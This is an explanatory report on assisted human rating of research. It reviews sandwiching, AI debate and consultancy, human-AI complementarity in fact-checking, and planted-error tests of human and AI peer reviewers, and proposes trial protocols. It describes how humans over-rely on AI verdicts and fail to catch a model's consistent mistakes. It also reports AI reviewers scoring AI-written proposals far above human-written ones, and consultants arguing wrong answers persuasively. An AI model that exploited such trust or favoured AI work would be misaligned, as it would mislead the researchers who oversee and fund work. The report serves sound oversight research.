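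The study had too few graders, and their task was too different from research evaluation, to establish that AI rates research better than juniors do. Nobody graded with AI help, so it also doesn't test juniors and AI together. But AI alone should be included in the comparison, because a model that is now well out of date did at least as well as these graders for less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues also found that AI graders did worse with a rubric split into weighted subcriteria than with the whole rubric at once. A tree of small questions may therefore be the wrong format for an AI grader even if it suits a junior.

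### Over-reliance and what to show the rater

A human and an AI together can judge more accurately than either alone if they make different mistakes, a property called complementarity. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) achieved this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, on a simpler task than judging research. Online workers and an AI fact-checker judged whether each of 1,918 AI-written sentences was accurate. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual workers 75.1%, and the workers' majority vote 80.6%.

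But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted workers when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Workers who saw only the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had selected avoided this over-reliance. When the fact-checker was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help, and when it was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted workers. Deciding the uncertain sentences by a majority vote of workers with this kind of help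 raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool had improved to 82.7% without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made workers less accurate. An organiser who finds that critiques help new juniors should therefore test again after a few months.

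Applying this to research is less straightforward because a criticism of a paper is already a judgement, whereas a fact-checker can give raters a quotation and leave the verdict to them. The closest equivalent is a critique that quotes the passage or code behind each point and gives no score, recommendation or statement of confidence. Giving juniors only the papers that an AI rater is unsure about could also backfire, because juniors may find those papers hardest too.

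### A planned trial with 50 students

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial that addresses the question much more directly. The paper is mainly about BLAZE, a system of AI agents that carry out research projects under human supervision. The trial would test AI feedback on 18 senior undergraduates, 20 master's students and 12 doctoral students.

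Each student would review four of ten manuscripts. After submitting a review that cannot be changed, half the students would reconsider the manuscript with AI feedback, and the other half would spend the same time reconsidering it alone. This separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of a second look. Everyone who gets feedback on a manuscript would see the same text, which contains no overall score or recommendation. Before the study, the researchers would test the AI system's criticisms on other manuscripts and withhold the types that proved unreliable or that they could not test well enough.

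At least three experts would list the major problems in each manuscript, and the main outcome is the share of these that a student finds. The plan also counts as harms any serious criticisms that are wrong and any correctly identified problems that a student later drops or weakens without good reason. When the paper came out in August 2026, the team had neither ethics approval nor participants, so the paper reports no results.

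The trial will be small. If the share of problems found has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between students, two groups of 25 have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

2.8 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 16 percentage points.

The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit, and rare harms would be even harder to detect. The plan also doesn't test the AI alone, but Yao and colleagues could do this with little extra work by scoring the AI's feedback against the experts' lists. If the trial also included a few senior reviewers, it could show how closely the assisted students match the people they might replace.

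### AI reviewers' preference for AI-written work

AI systems write much of the alignment research that laboratories want rated, so it matters whether AI critics favour AI-written work. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) collected four one-page proposals for each of eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc wrote one proposal and three AI models wrote the others, all from the same title, background and goal. Reviewers scored the proposals without knowing who wrote each one.

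| Reviewer | Average for human-written proposals (1–5) | Average for AI-written proposals (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Four faculty members and senior postdocs | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

Nobody carried out the projects to see which plans worked, so this gap doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were wrong. The rubric rewarded features that language models readily supply, such as a timeline and a list of tools, though the human reviewers used the same rubric and saw no difference. With only eight human-written proposals, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Removing names would be a poor remedy, since both AI reviewers identified the origin of all 32 proposals from the text.

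*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 70 proposals by student teams. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to teams that had worked with AI, while human reviewers saw almost no difference. The two kinds of team addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap.

AI reviewers can also be too generous to weak work in general. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers. The model's scores were close to the humans' for good papers but too high for papers the humans had rated poorly. Its reviews also focused more on experimental rigour and technical implementation, while the human reviews stressed novelty and clarity. A junior who relied on such a critic might pass a paper with careful experiments but no new ideas.

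None of these studies tested whether people who read an AI critique pick up the AI system's preferences. If they do, human-written proposals could lose funding to AI-written ones. An organiser could test this by having a model rewrite some human proposals without changing their content, then checking whether assisted raters score the new versions higher.

### A protocol for assisted rating

The following procedure combines the most useful parts of these studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

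1. The junior reads the paper, gives a score, names its most serious problem and submits both. Neither can be changed later. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making a decision before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance.
2. The junior then sees one AI critique with no more than five points. Each point quotes the text or code it is about, and the critique contains no score or verdict.
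3. The junior marks each point as confirmed, wrong or undecided, and copies the passage or result that settles it. If the critique claims that something is missing, the junior searches the paper and its appendices. If it demands an extra experiment, the junior checks whether respected papers in the subfield include one. Undecided points that could change the verdict go to a senior.
4. The junior gives a final score and a reason for any change.
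5. The software records both scores, the marks, the critique and the time spent on each step.
6. For a random share of papers, the junior gets the same extra time but no critique. For another random share, the organiser adds one criticism that is known to be false. Raters know that this sometimes happens but not where.

The procedure takes longer than having a junior work alone, because the junior still reads the whole paper before checking the critique. If reading takes 30 minutes and checking each of five points takes three, the time per paper rises from 30 minutes to 45. Showing the critique first would save time, but the laboratory would lose its record of what the junior thought independently.

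The organiser can use the log to calculate what the critique contributed. The figures below are invented and cover two sets of 200 reports for which they already know the correct verdict.

| | With a critique | With extra time only |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict right | 150 | 150 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 30 | 10 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Final verdict right | 168 (84%) | 156 (78%) |

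The juniors with critiques improved by nine percentage points, but a second look alone would have produced three of those, so the critique added six. If the AI system's own verdicts were right on 88% of the same reports, the organiser should use those verdicts and give the juniors other work, such as checking the reports on which the AI system gives different verdicts when run again. If the AI system was right on only 80%, the juniors are worth keeping. The organiser should then read the 12 cases in which a critique led a junior to abandon a correct verdict, because they may share a type of false criticism that the critic can be told to leave out.

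## What experiments with assisted non-expert judges show

AI safety researchers have tested assisted judges since 2022, mostly on exam questions, stories, summaries and code rather than research papers. In these experiments, people who lack some expertise judge difficult material with an AI system's help, and the researchers compare their answers with a known standard. The early results were encouraging, but more recent studies, whose judges were in a situation more like a junior rater's, were less encouraging.

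### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment known as sandwiching. The researcher picks a fuzzy task on which an AI model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model and tries to reach the judgements that the more capable group would have made. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program supervise a model that writes code, and software engineers set the standard.

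The weaker judges may use any help that doesn't come from the experts. Cotra suggests using AI models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and dividing the problem among many people. The experts only check the final result. The aim is to find a method of supervision that people could trust when no expert is available. In research evaluation, juniors would be the weaker judges and seniors would do the checking.

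Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were the first to try this, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key took the place of the experts. One group answered four-option questions from specialised exams. Another answered four-option questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

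| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants using the model did better than either the participants or the model did alone, and closed nearly 40% of the gap between the model's best score and the experts'. But the experiment was small, with four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues had recruited five for each and left out one who outperformed the model without help. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires judges weaker than the model, but a laboratory would want to keep such people. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when rating new research.

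### A simpler explanation of the early success

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped participants, for example when they asked about each option separately. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that much of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

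A rough calculation shows that this strategy could be enough. Suppose participants knew the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guessed among four options on the others. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43.

If they accepted the model's direct answer whenever they did not know, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%,

which is almost exactly what they achieved. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model did equally well on the questions people knew and the ones they didn't. But it shows that people and a model can beat either alone without anyone detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning.

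A junior rater could use the same strategy only if they had knowledge that the AI system lacks, and this advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows. The strategy does not explain the result on the stories, where participants could check the model's answers by asking it for quotations or unusual words and searching the text for them.

### Critiques of summaries and code

In Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, paid workers looked for faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Workers without help found this flaw 27% of the time, while those who saw up to eight AI-written criticisms found it 45% of the time, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

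Assisted workers made more criticisms, and the writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of them valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted workers' criticisms. Assistance also made workers stricter. They gave summaries written by the model an average score of 4.9 out of 7 with help and 5.6 without it. The experiment did not measure how many of the intended flaws were already in the AI system's list, so the workers may have done little more than choose from it.

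*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) studied code review, where the reviewers more clearly lacked skill. They were contractors experienced in Python who sometimes did not know enough about the program's subject. They spent a median of 50 minutes per task, but ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, both caught many more of the inserted bugs.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that people using CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. These preferences are weaker evidence than a count of real bugs, especially because the contractors comparing the critiques could have had the same gaps in their knowledge as those who wrote them.

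### Debate and the choice of comparison

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, reasoning that each side would expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments, many of which used the same collection of stories as Bowman and colleagues. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. A year later, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models helped weaker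 judges in the same arrangement, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges believed them more often.

However, consultancy is a weak baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right only 50% of the time, because the researcher has told the consultant to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. A laboratory would instead ask its AI system for the answer it rates most likely, a setup researchers call open consultancy. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% by always agreeing. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

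### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants questions that they were unlikely to be able to answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four two-option questions, once before and once after talking to GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

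Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. On the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong, participants gave the correct final answer only 72 times, which is worse than guessing. In 40 of those cases, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods would not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

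Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is relevant to laboratories because they need methods that help when the AI system is mistaken.

A second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

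Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. This pattern is what one would expect if most people who saw an answer ended up agreeing with it, but ten people are too few to show that the AI answers held back the best researchers.

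After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who checks five claims in a wrong answer and finds four of them true may feel reassured, even though the false fifth claim is what makes the answer wrong.

Studies of debate have had more positive results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, and both groups judged claims about it more accurately after a debate than after one-sided advice from a consultant. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial beliefs.

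Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited about half of these judges for holding a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in short turns. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% under consultancy.

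The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance on a question with two options. With about 90 judges in the debate condition, the margin of error is roughly 10 points. These judges also started ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Five commercial AI models that were weaker than the debater scored between about 85% and 93% on the same questions before reading any debate. The comparison is unfair to the humans, because Carro and colleagues chose many of them for their false beliefs, but a laboratory that wanted correct answers would still have done better to ask one of those models.

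Pooling independent answers worked best. Accuracy reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several judges who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident votes. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Together, the newer studies make Bowman and colleagues' result look less general. When people know little that the model doesn't, its help brings their accuracy towards the model's but rarely beyond it. The clearest exception is the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, who used people's answers only where the AI system was unsure. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this hybridization and distinguish it from rater assistance, in which a person sees the AI system's help on every item.

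### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in these experiments were weak for different reasons. Some lacked information, such as those who could not see the story or had no time to read it. They were competent readers and could have answered the question if shown the right paragraph. Others lacked skill or background knowledge. Someone who has never studied evidence law can read a whole rule and still not see which exception applies.

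Experimenters can create a lack of information more easily than a lack of skill. One reader of Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time or withholding some facts. But help that works for these judges, such as a quotation that supplies a missing fact, may not work for people who lack the skill to recognise why the fact matters.

In the hypothetical paper discussed earlier, about a lie detector for language models, the researchers tested the detector only on lies they had told the model to tell. A busy senior who has read only the abstract does not know this. If an AI assistant quotes the sentence about the instructions, the senior will probably see that the detector may be reacting to the instruction instead of the lie. A junior may have already read that sentence and thought it described a sensible way to collect lies. The assistant then has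 to explain the problem to the junior, who has to judge whether the explanation is right.

Debate helped judges in experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, where a text was hidden from the judges. The evidence that debate helps is weaker when no text is hidden. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues, who used AI models as judges, found no consistent advantage of debate over letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

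AI debaters may not yet meet that condition for alignment research. On *TASTE*, the best AI model matched experienced researchers' preferences less often than Baig and colleagues expect other researchers to. If juniors' agreement rate falls between those two, debates could make them worse at choosing proposals. But AI models are much better than many juniors at checking code and statistics, so debates about those might help them.

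Another reader of Cotra's post compared the problem to writing a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not the business. People have had this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually get a better contract. In reply to a similar worry, Cotra agreed that work can look good to people without being good, but expected attempts at sandwiching to lead to better methods. So far, the studies of non-expert judges fit the reader's pessimism better than Cotra's expectation, though they tested simple methods.

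### Differences between these tasks and research evaluation

Nearly all of these studies scored judges against an answer key, but for a research proposal even the experts may not know the answer. Saunders and colleagues are a partial exception. They asked the writer of a misleading summary whether a judge had found its flaw, though the writer knew exactly what the flaw was. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) moves further from an answer key. A non-expert user steers a model on an open-ended software task, and expert evaluation measures how closely the result matches what the user wanted. Ye and Benton applied sandwiching to plans for alignment experiments, but AI models played both the expert and the weaker judge.

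Recchia et al. and Carro et al. told judges that exactly one of two answers was correct, so evidence against one supported the other. In research evaluation, by contrast, two objections to a paper can both be right or both be wrong. The studies of summaries and code were less restrictive, because reviewers could report any number of faults. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) falls between these designs, since people decided whether real court files satisfied each of several legal requirements. Those requirements were set in advance, though, and choosing the requirements is often the hard part of evaluating research.

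A judge can check a claim about a story, summary or program by reading the original. Recchia and colleagues' second study removed the fixed text and let people search the internet, but an expert could still have settled each question from existing sources. Carro and colleagues gave judges only the debaters' arguments, and after reading them, individual judges were right just 54% to 63% of the time, depending on the debate condition. In an alignment paper, a junior rater can look up what the researchers did, but can only weigh arguments about whether an honesty test on a current model reveals anything about a much more capable one. No study here tested judges on a question of that kind.

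None of these studies had people spend days on one item, as a careful reader of a difficult paper might. The longest typical time was 50 minutes, for the code reviewers. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers worked on the project for weeks but spent only about 20 minutes on each question, and few took longer when the rules allowed it. More time could help juniors by letting them rerun experiments, but it could also strengthen confirmation bias, as doing research did for the freelancers. The study of court files shows how a time limit can distort results. Reviewers had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Under that rule, a research rater would approve anything they had no time to check.

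Most of the AI-written criticisms in Saunders and colleagues' experiment pointed out something missing from a summary. This is encouraging, but a judge can check a summary against the full text, while a paper that lacks a control experiment has no complete version for comparison. The judge has to think of the missing experiment, and the judges in Ought's study of film reviews often failed to notice missing evidence even in a short argument. None of these human experiments measured whether help makes people better at finding omissions in research.

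### A sandwiching study on alignment papers

A laboratory could relax most of these conditions by using its own past projects. Suppose it collects 48 unpublished reports of alignment experiments whose main claim it later confirmed or found to be wrong. Of these claims, 24 were correct, 12 were wrong because of a visible mistake, such as a bug, and 12 were wrong because of an omission, such as a missing control. Neither the judges nor the AI system could look up the outcome. Two senior experts would spend an hour on each report checking that the later evidence settled whether the claim was correct, and the laboratory would replace any report on which they disagreed.

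The judges would be students and recent graduates with some machine-learning training but no connection to the projects. The organiser should keep the ones who turn out to be exceptionally good. Each judge would get 12 reports and two hours for each, with access to the code, and would fall at random into one of three groups:

- juniors working alone
- juniors who see the AI system's verdict and its reasons
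- juniors who see the AI system's best arguments for and against the main claim, with quotations but no verdict

The two arguments should be equally long and avoid unnecessary jargon. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) set out to test for biases related to verbosity and jargon, among others, in a planned sample of 400 human judges.

Judges would say whether the main claim holds and, if not, name the flaw that invalidates it. For a false claim, an answer would count as correct only if it named the real flaw, so nobody could score well by rejecting everything. The AI system would answer the same questions alone. Eight other senior experts would each judge six of the reports under the same conditions, to show how much better an expert would do.

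If judges are right about 60% of the time, chance alone gives their scores on 12 reports a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Real differences in ability might raise it to 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, each group needs about

2 × (2.8 × 16 ÷ 10)² ≈ 40 judges.

Three groups would need 120 judges and 2,880 hours of work. That is a lot, but Recchia and colleagues' second study took roughly 1,700 hours. Having only 48 reports is a more serious limit. The AI system's score on them would estimate its score on reports in general only to within about 13 points, so a narrow win over it might not hold on a new set of reports.

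Before the study, the laboratory should commit to counting the help as a failure unless assisted juniors outscore both unassisted juniors and the AI system alone. Suppose unassisted juniors score 45%, assisted juniors 60% and seniors 75%. The help has closed half of the gap between juniors and seniors, but if the AI system scores 65% alone, it closes two thirds of that gap, and the help has failed.

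Two smaller comparisons could reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the average. Assisted juniors should do at least as well as unassisted ones on the reports that the AI system gets wrong. If they do worse, they are copying its mistakes and would be a poor check on it. The organiser should also compare the groups separately on visible mistakes and omissions. If assistance improves only the detection of visible mistakes, the laboratory could use assisted juniors for those and have seniors look for missing experiments.

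## Testing raters with planted errors

A laboratory that lacks dozens of old projects with known outcomes can instead test raters by inserting flaws into reports that appear sound and counting how many each rater finds. Medical journals have tested reviewers this way since the 1990s, and researchers now use the method mainly on AI systems. Unlike editors' grades, it measures whether a rater notices that a paper is wrong. But the scores depend heavily on the choice of errors, the instructions to raters, and the rules for what counts as finding an error.

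### Doctored papers at medical journals

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented trial report containing deliberate errors, and Godlee and colleagues sent *BMJ* reviewers a real paper to which they had added eight weaknesses. In both studies, the typical reviewer missed most of the flaws.

Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, later described what was probably the second of these tests. He recalled that none of 300 reviewers had found more than five of the eight errors. One of those reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education, saying they had told the *BMJ* that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. That reviewer would score at most three out of eight, despite reaching the right verdict and choosing to stop at three flaws.

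The *BMJ* then ran a larger trial to test whether training helps. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and they knew the papers belonged to a study. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to work through at home, and a control group got no training.

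On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, and the three groups did about equally well. The table gives the averages after training.

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, about six months after training | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

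Training helped reviewers find about one more error on the second paper. The difference was smaller on the third and no longer significant after adjustment.

The control group also did better on the third paper than on the second, without any training. Practice may have helped, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to spot. Some weaker reviewers had also dropped out, since those who reviewed only the first paper had found 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. An organiser therefore can't fairly compare a junior's score on one paper with a senior's score on another.

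*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports which errors the reviewers found. In all three papers, the reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

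If three reviewers each find 29% of the errors and search independently, together they find

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 64%.

Shared errors would make the true figure lower.

Most reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper, although they found fewer than a third of its major errors. A rater can therefore reach the right verdict while missing most of the errors, at least when a paper is very bad. An alignment report with a single serious flaw is harder to judge, because a rater who misses that flaw has no other reason to reject it.

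Schroter and colleagues balanced their groups by age and research training, but they compared types of reviewer training rather than junior and senior reviewers. Augusteijn and colleagues came closest to a breakdown by seniority, and in their study students and academics alike almost never mentioned a planted statistical error. There is still no good evidence from planted-error tests that senior experts miss fewer flaws than juniors.

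Readers other than *BMJ* reviewers have also missed most errors. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

### One flaw and 79 reviews at a machine-learning conference

Researchers ran a similar test at a leading machine-learning conference between 2022 and 2024. According to slides hosted by NeurIPS, they wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, where every reviewer should have read them. The conference's review process produced 79 reviews, and Kim and colleagues report in their study of ICML 2026 that only one identified the inserted flaw.

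One success in 79 reviews is a rate of about 1%, and even allowing for sampling error, the true rate is unlikely to be above 7%. But all the variants came from a single paper, so the result may reflect the difficulty of its three errors more than the ability of reviewers in general. The slides list generalisability as an important limitation. They also don't report separate rates for students and faculty, and one success is too few for a meaningful comparison.

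The researchers also gave the flawed papers to the AI model GPT-4. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025) reports that GPT-4 caught the most obvious flaws in every run, but caught a subtler one only when the prompt directed it to the relevant part of the manuscript. With that direction, GPT-4 had a much easier task than the reviewers, who had to find the relevant part themselves.

### What AI reviewers find

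Planted errors have since become a common way to test AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for current models, so Litvak made it harder by deleting information as well as changing it. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

The best of 11 systems, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one, Litvak had deleted the paper's statements about preregistration (recording the plan of a study in advance) and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the analyses that worked, but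 none of the systems raised this possibility.

Litvak recommends pooling the systems' findings because they are only partly correlated. But the 11 systems together missed seven errors in 100. If their misses had been fully independent, they would have missed fewer than one in 1,000. Some of the systems were the same model with different settings, which explains part of the overlap in their misses. Running the same model three times did not uncover additional errors.

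Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper and roughly seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the other comments were probably correct, because the original papers also had faults. But if each comment took three minutes to check, a junior would still need about two and a half hours per paper.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems such as contradictions, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change a second decimal place in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. AI systems reviewed three flawed copies of each paper, each with up to four errors, and one clean copy so that the study could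 measure false alarms.

Three models reviewed the papers with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the other was 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
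| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, combines models from three companies. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Detection rates generally rose with the severity of the error, but the strongest systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they flagged in clean copies were clearly false. This false-positive rate is the share of flags that are false, not the share of sound papers wrongly criticised, and it can rise even when the number of false flags falls. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5's clearly false flags on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. An organiser should therefore also count false flags per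 paper, since each one takes up a rater's time.

The false-positive rate differed greatly by type of criticism. Among the stronger systems, 67% of the mathematical objections to clean machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections across both fields. Other AI models made most of these judgements. Humans checked them for just one paper, and only for whether planted errors had been detected, so the ranking of systems is probably more trustworthy than the exact false-positive rates.

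### Why detection rates differ so much

Part of the explanation is that asking a model for a review does not make it search for errors. In *ReviewerGPT* (2023), models did better on 13 short papers when the prompt asked for errors instead of a review. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on astrophysics papers with the short and long prompts and the same tools. Their records show that with the short prompt, it only read each paper and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' claims, and its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.

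Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and tested whether two models with publicly available weights could find them. A brief instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models did worse when they could see the figures, and half of the reviews they wrote without seeing the figures described figures anyway.

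Models given the same prompt also differ in skill and knowledge. With the short prompt, the best and worst of Zubeldia and colleagues' three main models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, mostly because of errors in mathematics and numbers. Two small models that other developers had trained to review machine-learning papers found fewer than 3% of the errors even in that field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, from which it apparently learned to write reviews but not to find mistakes.

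Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system caught more than 26.7%, including Claude Code, which could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, opening the papers gave Skepthical no clear advantage, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature in training.

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the choice of model can. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 errors, each designed to invalidate a key claim in a machine-learning paper. A model had to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 included the right passage 39.1% of the time when it could list ten, and 19.2% when it could list three. With the same ability, it would have scored higher on a test that accepted any number of comments.

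Litvak notes that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen et al., 2026) reported a detection rate of 71.6% for its best system on papers from eight scientific fields. This is close to Litvak's own best result, but the papers, errors and systems were different, so the match doesn't mean that AI reviewers generally find 71% of errors. Models released since most of these tests may do considerably better. The findings on how much the prompt and scoring matter will probably stay useful longer than the percentages.

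### What a fair comparison of people and models needs

These studies tested AI systems and human reviewers under different conditions, so they don't show that AI systems find two or three times as many errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were unpaid, read reports of medical trials, and could stop once they had enough reasons to reject a paper. Most of the AI systems read other kinds of papers with other errors, and some could make dozens of comments. The test at the machine-learning conference was the closest to a fair comparison because GPT-4 read the same flawed papers as the reviewers, but GPT-4 had more specific instructions.

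In a fair comparison, people and models would get the same copies, instructions, and tools. Both would rank their objections by importance and have the same limit on how many they could submit, because a junior who names the three worst problems is doing a harder task than a model that gets 51 attempts. Scorers should put the answers into a common format so that they can't tell who wrote them. Each rater's false alarms should appear next to the detection rate.

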